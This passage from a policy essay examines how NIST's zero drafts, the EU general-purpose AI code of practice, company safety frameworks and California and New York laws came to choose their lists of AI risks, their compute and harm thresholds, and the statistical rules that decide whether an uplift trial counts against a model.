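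NIST's reason is that the methods are changing too quickly to standardise. This is a strong argument because ISO standards commonly take around three years, and a biology benchmark written into a working draft could be useless before the final ballot. The outline puts specific methods in an appendix, as a catalogue that NIST calls "necessarily incomplete". An appendix to an ISO standard can contain requirements, but a catalogue like this would normally be for information only, so a company could claim conformity without using any of the methods in it.

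The outline is stricter about documentation. Evaluators should explain what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are, how long the results will stay valid, and why they prioritised one objective over another. A company that followed this advice would give outsiders more to criticise, even if it had chosen the test itself.

NIST was open about these choices. It first asked reviewers what they would change about the "general direction and structure", and it specifically raised the decision to put methods in an appendix. This invites broader changes than a request for missing practices within a fixed scope. NIST is also writing about methods elsewhere, including in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and its draft guidance on uplift.

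### What commenters asked for

Reviewers had about six weeks to comment. Their comments only partly matched the obvious guess that companies would welcome a vague framework and everyone else would ask for firm rules.

TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, praised NIST for not mandating methods but asked for much more detail about them. It wanted red-teaming moved from the appendix into the main text as a core step for high-risk systems, along with a library of standard metrics, a scheme for rating the severity of flaws, guidance on AI agents, and monitoring after release. Each organisation would choose its own metrics from the library, so companies would keep their discretion.

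The US Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025) makes eight recommendations, all of which also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date. Both documents use the unusual phrase "persona-based" red-teaming. The two groups may share members or have worked together, so anyone who counts comments to measure support for a change should be careful about counting these as two independent comments.

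The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the most capable models, argued instead in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that nobody can specify in advance everything a general-purpose model can do, the way they can for a program that only looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The Forum asked for a separate appendix on advanced models and pointed NIST to four of its own technical reports as material. It also asked for more on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with tools already available, including ones that don't use AI.

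If NIST agrees, the appendix on frontier models could start from text that frontier developers have already written. The Forum has good reason to offer its reports, since few others have described these practices in as much detail. But a critic of the appendix would then have to replace industry text already in NIST's draft, and would need experience similar to the developers'.

Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public models, made the most basic objection to the outline's structure, arguing that the standard should present TEVV as only one approach to evaluation, alongside benchmarking, exploratory work and studies of real-world effects. It also wanted rules for detecting leaked test questions, citing analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found directly in public sources and performance fell by 15% once that leakage was removed.

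Outside industry, the American College of Radiology, which represents people who use AI products more than they build them, responded in *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025). The College found that the outline lacked key terms such as drift, the gradual change in a system's performance or data, and did not reconcile its vocabulary with ISO/IEC 22989, the existing standard on AI terms. It considered the treatment of testing after release inadequate and asked NIST to explain "ontological and epistemological questions", a fair request given that doctors might have to apply the standard. In *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), an individual commenter, rafalfryc, asked for rules on how much access auditors get to a model and for open-source models to be exempt from auditing.

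Industry and the radiologists agreed on monitoring after release, and neither asked NIST to abandon the framework. They differed more in what they could offer. The Forum had reports ready to adapt, and Hugging Face had its evaluation platform and methods for finding leaked questions. The College mostly identified gaps for NIST to fill. So did the individual who asked about auditors' access, the subject on which developers have the most to lose.

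Nobody can yet tell which of these requests succeeded, because on 30 July 2026, a year after the outline appeared, NIST's project page still listed no full TEVV draft. NIST had announced in May that a task group in its AI Consortium would work on the draft, and it expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August.

The task group is less open than the comment process. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, each must sign a research agreement that names everyone taking part, and members may publicly describe their involvement only in wording NIST has approved. NIST also wants to clear opinion pieces before members publish them. University departments and advocacy groups can still apply, and foreign organisations are welcome. But a member would find it harder to criticise the draft publicly than someone who had emailed a comment.

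### What comments changed in the documentation draft

The other zero draft is further along. Its topic was originally documentation of "system and data characteristics", but by September 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) covered only datasets and models. This leaves out the rest of an AI system, such as the filters that check a model's output before a user sees it.

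The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected, according to the CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and it had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. It wanted NIST to at least acknowledge that such documentation is important and promise to address it later.

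The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and kept the narrower scope. It leaves whole systems "to future work" because practice there is less mature, which is close to the minimum the group had requested. It also cites a "dearth of literature" on documenting systems, although the group had reported finding several frameworks. Amironesei and Dunietz may disagree with the group about whether those frameworks are good enough to standardise.

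This draft defines a "model" as only an architecture and its parameters, so a developer could conform to the standard while publishing nothing about the safeguards that keep its model from answering dangerous questions. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others, and invite reviewers to suggest one. A reviewer who wants safeguards covered therefore has to find a principle that NIST's own staff could not, or accept the exclusion.

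The drafters do make other changes easy to propose. They welcome replacement text but don't require it, and commenters can send an optional form, a marked-up copy, a list of concerns or an ordinary letter. The drafters also ask whether "documentation artifact" is the clearest name for a record describing a product. Comments become part of the public record, so it should be much easier to tell which objections NIST rejected for the zero drafts than for its benchmark guidance.

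### "No greater influence"

The 2025 TEVV outline says that once NIST has submitted the text, it will have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national body. This is correct as far as voting rights go. NIST has no vote in SC 42, the United States has one, and just over a third of the participating members that vote can normally stop the project from starting. NIST does not expect to maintain the document afterwards.

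But a typical contributor does not write the draft that everyone else comments on. By the time SC 42 votes, NIST will have chosen the topic, scope, definitions and order of the clauses. A delegate who wants prescribed methods will have to persuade the working group to change the kind of document it is writing. Even if the committee's rules give NIST only ordinary influence after submission, its influence on the final standard could still be large, because most of it would come before then.

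NIST may also do more after submission than the TEVV outline suggests. The 2026 documentation draft is more candid. In it, Amironesei and Dunietz write that the agency "expects to contribute heavily" through the ISO process, while remaining "just one voice among many". The project also needs a leader, and INCITS/AI could sensibly nominate a NIST employee who knows the text well. NIST could then suggest the replies to comments, much as Ecma did for Office Open XML. If a company's employee took the job, the company would gain some of the power that NIST had given up.

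The earlier cases also show limits on that power. Office Open XML lost its first ballot despite Microsoft's resources, and SC 42 could vote down a zero draft or return it for more work. NIST intends its framework to fit SC 42's own vocabulary and AI testing projects. Definitions taken from ISO will probably survive, but another drafter would likely have used them too.

NIST has a reasonable reply on participation as well. Few radiologists or civil-rights lawyers can spend three years attending SC 42 meetings, but they can write a letter, as The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights did in *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025). Without a zero draft, the first text would still come from someone, quite possibly a large company or a better-organised national body that had consulted fewer people. According to NIST's project page, the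 drafts "will likely still change" during formal standardisation. Both points are fair, but NIST would still have the power of the first draft, even if it used that power well and others could limit it.

INCITS/AI could reduce that power by sending SC 42 the draft along with a short list of the choices that commenters disputed and alternative wording for each. Delegates could then see, for example, what a standard with red-teaming in the main text would look like before they agreed to start from one without it. NIST already has most of the material in its public comments. SC 42's working drafts and comment forms normally circulate only among its members, so after submission outsiders will find it much harder to see who asked for a change and why the committee refused it.

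## How early drafts set the list of risks

Unlike SC 42, the EU published three drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI before the final version of July 2025, so anyone can check which risks each draft listed and which were later dropped. Most of the list predates the code and already appears in a few short documents that the White House, one AI company and a small non-profit produced between July and September 2023.

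### The texts of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of connecting a model to tools, the ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The promise was only a few lines long and did not specify any tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first frontier safety framework, took effect on 19 September. It covered two sources of catastrophe, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People might misuse a model, for example to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or to mount cyberattacks, or a model might act and spread on its own in ways its designers did not intend. Anthropic left bias, misinformation and privacy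 to its other work, and a footnote excluded harm from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. Anthropic was one of the seven companies and had not withdrawn its July promise, but its policy covered only catastrophes, so discrimination was missing from the text that other companies would use as a model.

Anthropic credited the approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out a week later. It illustrates the approach with two risks: help with biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR specialised in testing for autonomous replication and advised Anthropic on its test for that risk, so the subject its staff knew how to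 measure became half of the first policy. They may, however, have specialised in it because they thought it the most serious danger.

METR expected such policies to influence later rules. It wrote that regulators should not simply copy them, but that "having a wealth of existing practices to start from" could improve regulation.

### From companies to state laws

OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds for severe risks. Four more have joined since. The commitments do not name the risks, but governments at the summit named two in a separate statement: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight.

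Companies could therefore have written quite different lists, but most wrote similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover some form of cyberattack, but only two cover manipulation and two discrimination. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is the clearest exception. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, but not biological weapons. Evidently, a company with different customers could start from its own concerns.

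Companies also borrowed criteria for listing risks. Meta's framework of February 2025 covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenAI adopted almost the same conditions two months later and added that a risk must be measurable. Biased screening of job applicants would probably not meet either set of conditions, because it is neither new nor sudden.

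California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, included a similar list of risks. It covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, plus a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later without the catch-all. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with its own definition of the risks covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, and amendments in early 2026 replaced New York's definition with California's.

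SB 53 narrowed its definition of cyber risk to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to write malware but planned and ran the attack itself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, although most company frameworks treat that case as a central danger.

| Text | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
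|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Self-copying | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| METR, September 2023 | Biological | As part of replication | Replication | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), 2024 | Yes | On critical infrastructure | Crimes with limited oversight | No | No |
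| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Yes | Only as a crime by a model acting alone | Crimes by a model acting alone | No | No |
| EU code, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must consider, no fixed test |
| SB 53, September 2025, and amended RAISE Act | Yes | Only without human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| Twelve company frameworks, December 2025 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12, including automated AI research | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

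The US government's testing framework of 2026 is missing from the table because officials have not published it.

### The EU code goes from six risks to four

The code built on earlier texts. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and an explanatory passage in the Act gives examples, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. That passage closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023, which had expanded the White House commitments.

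Some of the early wording reappeared almost unchanged more than a year later. The companies' July 2023 promise concerned lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, refers to lower barriers in the "development, design, acquisition, and use of weapons". As with the copied trade treaties, the match does not prove that drafters starting from scratch would have named a different risk.

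The November 2024 draft listed six risks, which DLA Piper summarises in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. The table traces these risks, and privacy, from that draft to the final text.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
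| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Moved into loss of control | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Required | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Required | Required if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Covered by a required search for further risks |
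| Privacy | Not on the main list | Additional risk to consider | Optional | Covered by a required search for further risks |

The November draft listed the risks, and the December draft added the considerations used to choose them. Some concern the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether it is reversible. Others are practical. A risk should appear in major international guidance, developers should be able to assess it, and "existing work" by developers, scientists or others should have shown that at least part of it can be assessed.

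That last condition lets earlier documents directly shape the code. A company that built a biology test in 2023 helped create the established practice that qualified biology for the list in 2024. The condition also favours academic work, since academics had measured bias in language models for years and discrimination was still on the December list. The requirement for international recognition is partly circular, because one of the four documents cited as evidence of recognition was the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both that report and one of the code's working groups.

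The December draft warned readers not to treat unchanged wording as settled, because the drafters might not have got to it yet. The March 2025 draft then moved discrimination to an optional list, together with privacy and other threats to fundamental rights.

They gave two reasons. First, systemic risks had to arise from a model's high-impact capabilities, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they did not think discrimination arose this way. Second, they considered these risks "better addressed" by the rest of the AI Act and by EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

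The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) disputed both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). On the first, it cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. It also argued that a model's reach should count, because thousands of products may repeat the same fault. On the second, it pointed out that most of the Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The online-platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital-markets law requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

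CDT persuasively describes the gaps in the other laws. Its argument about the definition is less convincing, because the Act does use the word "specific", and discrimination by software is much older than frontier models. The drafters had a legal argument that did not depend on any company's framework. But they had the same definition in November and December, when they kept discrimination on the list.

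Making discrimination an optional risk affected more than one test. Developers had to define an unacceptable level of danger for every risk on the required list. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified, so if a developer did not select discrimination, nobody else had to examine it.

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups objected, among other things, that the code would become a poor model for formal standards because it would give standards writers no starting point for identifying harm to fundamental rights. The code's preamble describes it as a possible bridge to European standards, so these critics were already worried about its role as a first draft of those standards. Several members of the European Parliament also protested. In *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the March draft, Hugging Face objected instead that the list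 required too much. It considered cyberattack by far the most concrete of the four required risks, and expected the duty to assess all four to shut out smaller developers and researchers.

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) kept the four required risks and replaced the optional list with a procedure. A developer must draw up its own list of further risks from five broad types, then decide which are systemic and assess those as well. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes that one of the five types is risks to fundamental rights. The critics therefore regained a requirement that developers consider discrimination, though not a guarantee that they test for it. A company may still apply the Act's definition as the March drafters did, decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, and leave it unassessed.

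### Access to the chairs

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The EU's AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. Before they published anything, they had 427 submissions from a public consultation. They also had the results of a workshop held only for providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

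Everyone else in the process had two weeks to comment on the November draft through an online form, which the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces. They could give each measure one of four ratings, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and add short explanations. Answers about transparency could run to 2,000 characters, but answers about the list of risks were limited to 500, or about 80 words, so participants could name a missing risk but had far too little space to make a case for it.

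The form also asked which risks the chairs should prioritise adding to the main list, but not which they should remove. The list shrank anyway, which suggests that the form's wording did not cause the change.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had privileged access. Providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops, while other participants could do little more in many of the larger meetings than vote for one another's written questions. Executives at Google and Meta had publicly attacked the draft code in February, a month before the chairs made assessing the risk of discrimination optional.

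There are reasonable replies to this criticism. The AI Act itself allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up the code and gives civil society a supporting role. The chairs also needed information that providers had about their own testing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which announced the March draft, promised extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on others' models. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, had taken part since the beginning, and its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the chairs' openness. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Manipulation stayed on the required list, although few companies tested for it, and Meta refused to sign the final code.

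Providers met with the authors before the first draft existed, when it was easiest to suggest a list of risks. The evidence doesn't settle whether company pressure removed discrimination from the list. The AI Office kept responses to the form confidential and published no transcript of the provider workshops. The timing fits the complaint, but it fits a legal rethink just as well.

### Operations, deaths and dollars

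Numbers are easier to trace from one document to another than risks are, because a copied number leaves little room for interpretation. Regulators often decide whether rules apply to a model based on how much computation went into training it. This figure is a crude guide to the model's ability, but a developer can calculate it before running any tests.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The figure was a placeholder until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria. SB 1047 used it four months later, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act then did too. It has remained in use even though President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones,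 but a year later he signed SB 53 with the same threshold. He may have objected to it less because SB 53 imposed much lighter duties.

Biden's order set a second threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. That threshold would have covered some of the small, specialised models Newsom was worried about. None of the state bills included it.

In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a figure Enzai's *EU AI Act* quotes in a guide to the code. Within weeks of that decision, American drafters looking at the same models chose 10²⁶. The EU wanted to cover the best models already on sale, while Biden's order was aimed at the next generation. Each side has since kept its figure, while the number of models above both has grown. If drafters had gone back to the evidence each time, at least one of the later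 American bills would probably have set a different threshold.

In a less conspicuous example, the December 2024 draft of the EU code suggested that developers reassess a model in training after every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as computing power. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to evaluate its models after every four-fold increase. A drafter working from scratch could as easily have picked three or ten instead of four.

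Figures for deaths and damage travelled less well.

| Text | Training computation | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No threshold for scope | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | No figure |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10²⁵ | No figure |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | 10²⁶ and more than $100 million in training costs | Mass casualties or $500 million |
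| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 10²⁶ and more than $100 million in training costs | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| SB 53, September 2025, and amended RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with the main duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its harm thresholds at thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same scale as Anthropic's. Legislators started with a damage threshold at least two hundred times smaller, $500 million in SB 1047, and newer laws raised it to $1 billion. SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined. An early version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 people, as New York's bill did, and the final version lowered it to 50. The newer laws are therefore looser than SB 1047 on property damage but more exact on casualties.

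Companies' choice of the scale of harm therefore did not bind California or New York. Politicians have an intuition about how many deaths are too many, and would find it hard to defend a law that ignored a disaster with 900 victims, but few people have any intuition about 10²⁶ operations. This fits the anchoring experiments, in which an opening figure most influences people with no firm view. However, legislators may also have copied the computing threshold because a shared figure makes compliance simpler.

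SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. This requirement may exclude more harms than the law's thresholds for casualties and financial damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, the law would not count the deaths together, so they would not qualify as a catastrophic risk. California's legislators knew about this danger, because they addressed chatbots and self-harm in a separate law in the same session.

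### A list or a search

Risk managers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power rarely begin with a list of dangers. Ziosi and colleagues compared five company frameworks with international risk standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management in general and ISO 14971 on medical devices. The standards tell an organisation to look for risks by examining where harm could come from, what events could follow, whom they would affect, and how reliable its information is. Company frameworks usually name the risks at the start and go straight to testing for them.

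*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had listed yet.

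The low scores reflect the companies' written commitments, not the quality of their testing. Stelling and colleagues note that nuclear and aviation firms had decades and many accidents in which to develop theirs. The criteria also reflect one organisation's idea of good practice, since Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that proposes risk-management methods. Three SaferAI staff also helped write the comparison with international standards, so the two studies are not independent. Both are most useful for showing what a safety engineer from another industry might have drafted in 2023. Such an engineer would have asked each company to run an open search for risks and justify what it left out.

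Such a draft might not have led to more testing. A company that identifies its own risks can leave out biology, whereas the EU code's preset list removes that choice. Standards writers have also had little practice with general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The final EU code combines the two approaches by listing four compulsory risks and having companies search for others. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the working group responsible for the list, and the search became more prominent in the published drafts between March and July 2025.

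### Copying or the same evidence

Any competent author in 2023 or 2025 would have named biological weapons and cyberattacks, whoever had written first, so their presence on the list is little evidence of the power of early drafts. Biologists were warning about AI and biological weapons before any company had a framework, and later trials found that models helped novices a good deal on some biology tasks. The risk of cyberattacks was obvious because software that can write code can also attack it.

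The people behind these lists were also less separate than the number of documents suggests. In May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by a group led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, listed cyberattack, weapons, manipulation, deception and self-proliferation among the abilities worth testing for. Its co-authors included Christiano, whose ideas Anthropic adopted that September, Bengio, who later became a chair of the EU code, and Markus Anderljung, who became a vice-chair. When people who wrote one list together later produce similar lists elsewhere, they may be copying the first or may still hold the same views, so the later lists are not independent confirmation of it.

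The more informative risks are those where the evidence and the earlier texts point in different directions. Discrimination is the best example. Researchers had documented it more thoroughly than loss of control, the White House commitments and the AI Act both mentioned it, and the first two drafts of the code required companies to address it. It should have stayed if evidence alone had decided the list, but the March 2025 list left it out and looked much more like the companies' frameworks as a result. Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent are another example. They never reached the required list, even though the AI Office asked about them specifically in its form and nobody doubted that people were using AI to make them.

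The EU kept manipulation on its list of risks, although a list that simply followed company practice would have dropped it. Only two of the twelve company frameworks cover manipulation, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its own tracked risks in April 2025, between the March draft and the final code. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, two months after the code came out, so the code may have influenced the company.

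The inclusion of radiological and nuclear weapons is a smaller clue to where the list came from. Most of the published evidence of uplift concerns biology, and five of the eleven frameworks that name weapons list only biological or chemical ones. Yet every draft of the EU code and both state laws include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Drafters most likely adopted the whole acronym, probably from defence policy, where it had been a standard category for decades, and not from Anthropic.

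No single document explains all of these cases, but most of them fit the focus of Anthropic's 2023 policy on sudden, very large harm that comes directly from what a model can do. That focus includes election manipulation but excludes discrimination, however strong the evidence for it. Meta's and OpenAI's conditions for new risks, the "specific to high-impact capabilities" test in EU law, and the single-incident requirement in SB 53 all sort risks in roughly the same way. Later authors changed individual entries fairly freely but seldom questioned the sorting. They may have had good reason, since a document on extreme risks has to leave some risks out, and other laws cover some of those. But the same companies had a different starting point available only two months earlier, in the wider White House list of July 2023.

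METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template for companies, draws mainly on the final EU code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of existing company policies. A company that fills in the template will name the same four risks as the code, so company lists will be harder to tell apart from the EU's. The company's framework may then count as established practice when the EU next revises its list.

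## How a draft decides what counts as a passing result

A standard that lists biological weapons as a risk must also define which test results count against a model. This definition requires seven choices: the comparison group, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, what counts as success, how large a difference is too large, how to account for chance, who has the burden of proof, and who may grant an exception. Changing any one of these choices can turn a failure into a pass, even if the model stays the same.

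### One trial, four verdicts

Suppose a company runs an uplift trial with 200 novices and lets a random half use a new model as well as the web. Twenty of the 100 people without the model complete the laboratory protocol, compared with 32 of the 100 with it. The success rate with the model is 12 percentage points higher than the base rate without it, or 1.6 times as high.

Another 200 novices would have produced somewhat different numbers. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Here the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is √(20 × 80/100 + 32 × 68/100), or about 6.1 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 12-point rise, from just below 0 to 24 points. Because the interval includes zero, the rise is not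 statistically significant by the usual test.

This trial's result would pass under some of four plausible rules and fail under others. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often each rule would pass a harmless model and a dangerous one, assuming 20% of novices succeed without help and each group has 100 people.

| Rule | Verdict on the invented trial | Chance of passing if the model adds nothing | Chance of passing if the model truly adds 15 points |
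|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails only if the rise is statistically significant | Pass | 97% | 33% |
| The model fails if the measured rise is 15 points or more | Pass | Over 99% | 47% |
| The model fails if measured success rises by half or more | Fail | 91% | 25% |
| The model fails unless the developer shows that the true rise is below 15 points | Fail | 75% | 3% |

The significance rule, which sounds like the scientific one, rarely fails a harmless model, but about one time in three it would pass a model that adds 15 points. The last rule almost always catches that model but fails a harmless one about one time in four. Larger trials would reduce both errors, but someone still has to decide which is worse, and a drafter can do so in a sentence that looks purely technical.

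### The comparison group

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests that evaluators consider measuring marginal risk, for example relative to a web search. The Forum accepts that absolute risk is sometimes the better measure. With bias, for example, whether a system is biased at all can matter more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. The Forum also wants experts to discuss openly which baseline to use.

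The choice of baseline could decide the result in the invented trial. If the comparison group had only textbooks, perhaps 5 people would have succeeded instead of 20, and the rise would have been 27 points. If the group could use a model already on sale, perhaps 28 would have succeeded, and the rise would have been 4 points.

Comparing each model with the last one also lets small increases add up. A company could release three models that raised the success rate from 20% to 32%, then to 44%, then to 56%. Each would pass a 15-point limit, but together they would add 36 points. The company could reasonably reply that holding back the third model protects nobody if the second is already on sale. That reply is weaker if the company sells the second model itself and could withdraw it. A draft could avoid the problem by requiring two comparisons, one with the newest tools and one with a fixed baseline.

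### How hard the testers try

Testers can underestimate a model by using it badly. Drawing out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, may take careful prompts, extra software tools or many attempts. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers elicitation experiments as part of designing an automated evaluation, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Wording alone can change a score substantially. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may respond differently to a question about making an explosive device than to one about homemade fireworks, and recommends several kinds of prompt for each task.

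In a trial with people, the novices write the prompts, so any effort to improve the prompts goes into training the novices. Suppose a two-hour lesson on using the model would raise the number who succeed from 32 of the 100 to 38. The rise would be 18 points, and the model would fail the 15-point rule. A company that wants to pass has little reason to pay for the lesson, yet it would probably prompt its model very carefully for a mathematics benchmark, where a high score attracts customers.

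A draft that requires only "reasonable effort" lets the tester decide how much effort is enough. It could instead set a minimum amount of training and time, or require testers to keep improving their methods until the results stop rising. Testing until results stop rising adapts better to new models, but it costs more and nobody knows beforehand when it will end.

### What counts as success

Laboratory work does not always end in a clear success or failure. Suppose two experts mark the novices' work in the invented trial and disagree about five of the 52 counted as successes, four of whom used the model. If success requires both experts to agree, the totals fall to 28 with the model and 19 without it. The ratio drops from 1.6 to 1.47, so the model now passes under the rule that it must not raise success by half.

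Disagreements like this are common in safety testing. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, so he held several training discussions and rounds of marking to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another thought such disagreement was real information, since people in different places worry about different stereotypes. He or she thought a benchmark should represent the range of views.

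Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items. Developers often handled this uncertainty by excluding borderline cases, which makes scores more consistent but removes the cases that might have been most informative about a model's judgement.

The number of attempts matters as well, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Two agents may both score 50%, one because it always completes the same half of the tasks and the other because it completes every task half the time. An attacker who can try five times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting the second agent to complete any given task, but the average score doesn't reflect this difference. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) brought research on the reliability of agents to NIST's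 attention during its consultation on the benchmark guidance.

### The threshold and the statistics

Drafters can set a threshold in percentage points or as a ratio, and the choice matters most when the base rate is very low or very high. A model that raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% adds only 4 points but triples the rate, while one that raises it from 60% to 72% adds 12 points but multiplies the rate by only 1.2. A limit in points is therefore lenient on tasks that few novices can do alone, which may include the most dangerous ones. A ratio can be too strict on these tasks, because with a base rate of 1% a single lucky novice could double the result.

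Neither form defines how much harm is acceptable. If 1,000 people attempted the protocol and the trial's results carried over to them, a 12-point rise would mean 120 more successes. Whether that is too many depends on what those successes could lead to, and a biologist has no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear. With so little guidance, committee members may anchor on the first number they see.

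A draft that sets a threshold also has to specify how the evidence should meet it. Under the rule that success must not rise by half, the invented model fails because its measured ratio is 1.6. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.98 to 2.6. If the draft let testers fail a model only when they were confident that the true ratio was at least 1.5, this model would pass.

Significance can depend on a single person. If 33 novices had succeeded with the model instead of 32, the interval would have started just above zero and the model would have failed. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the model helped, would find the rise significant even with 32. If a draft says "significant at the 5% level" without specifying the test, the same result could therefore pass or fail depending on which test is used.

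The size of the trial matters even more. With the same success rates and only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −5 to 29 points, and the model would pass the significance rule. With 200 in each group, it would run from about 3.5 to 20.5, and the model would fail. If the rule sets no minimum trial size, a company can improve a dangerous model's chance of passing by running a smaller, less expensive trial.

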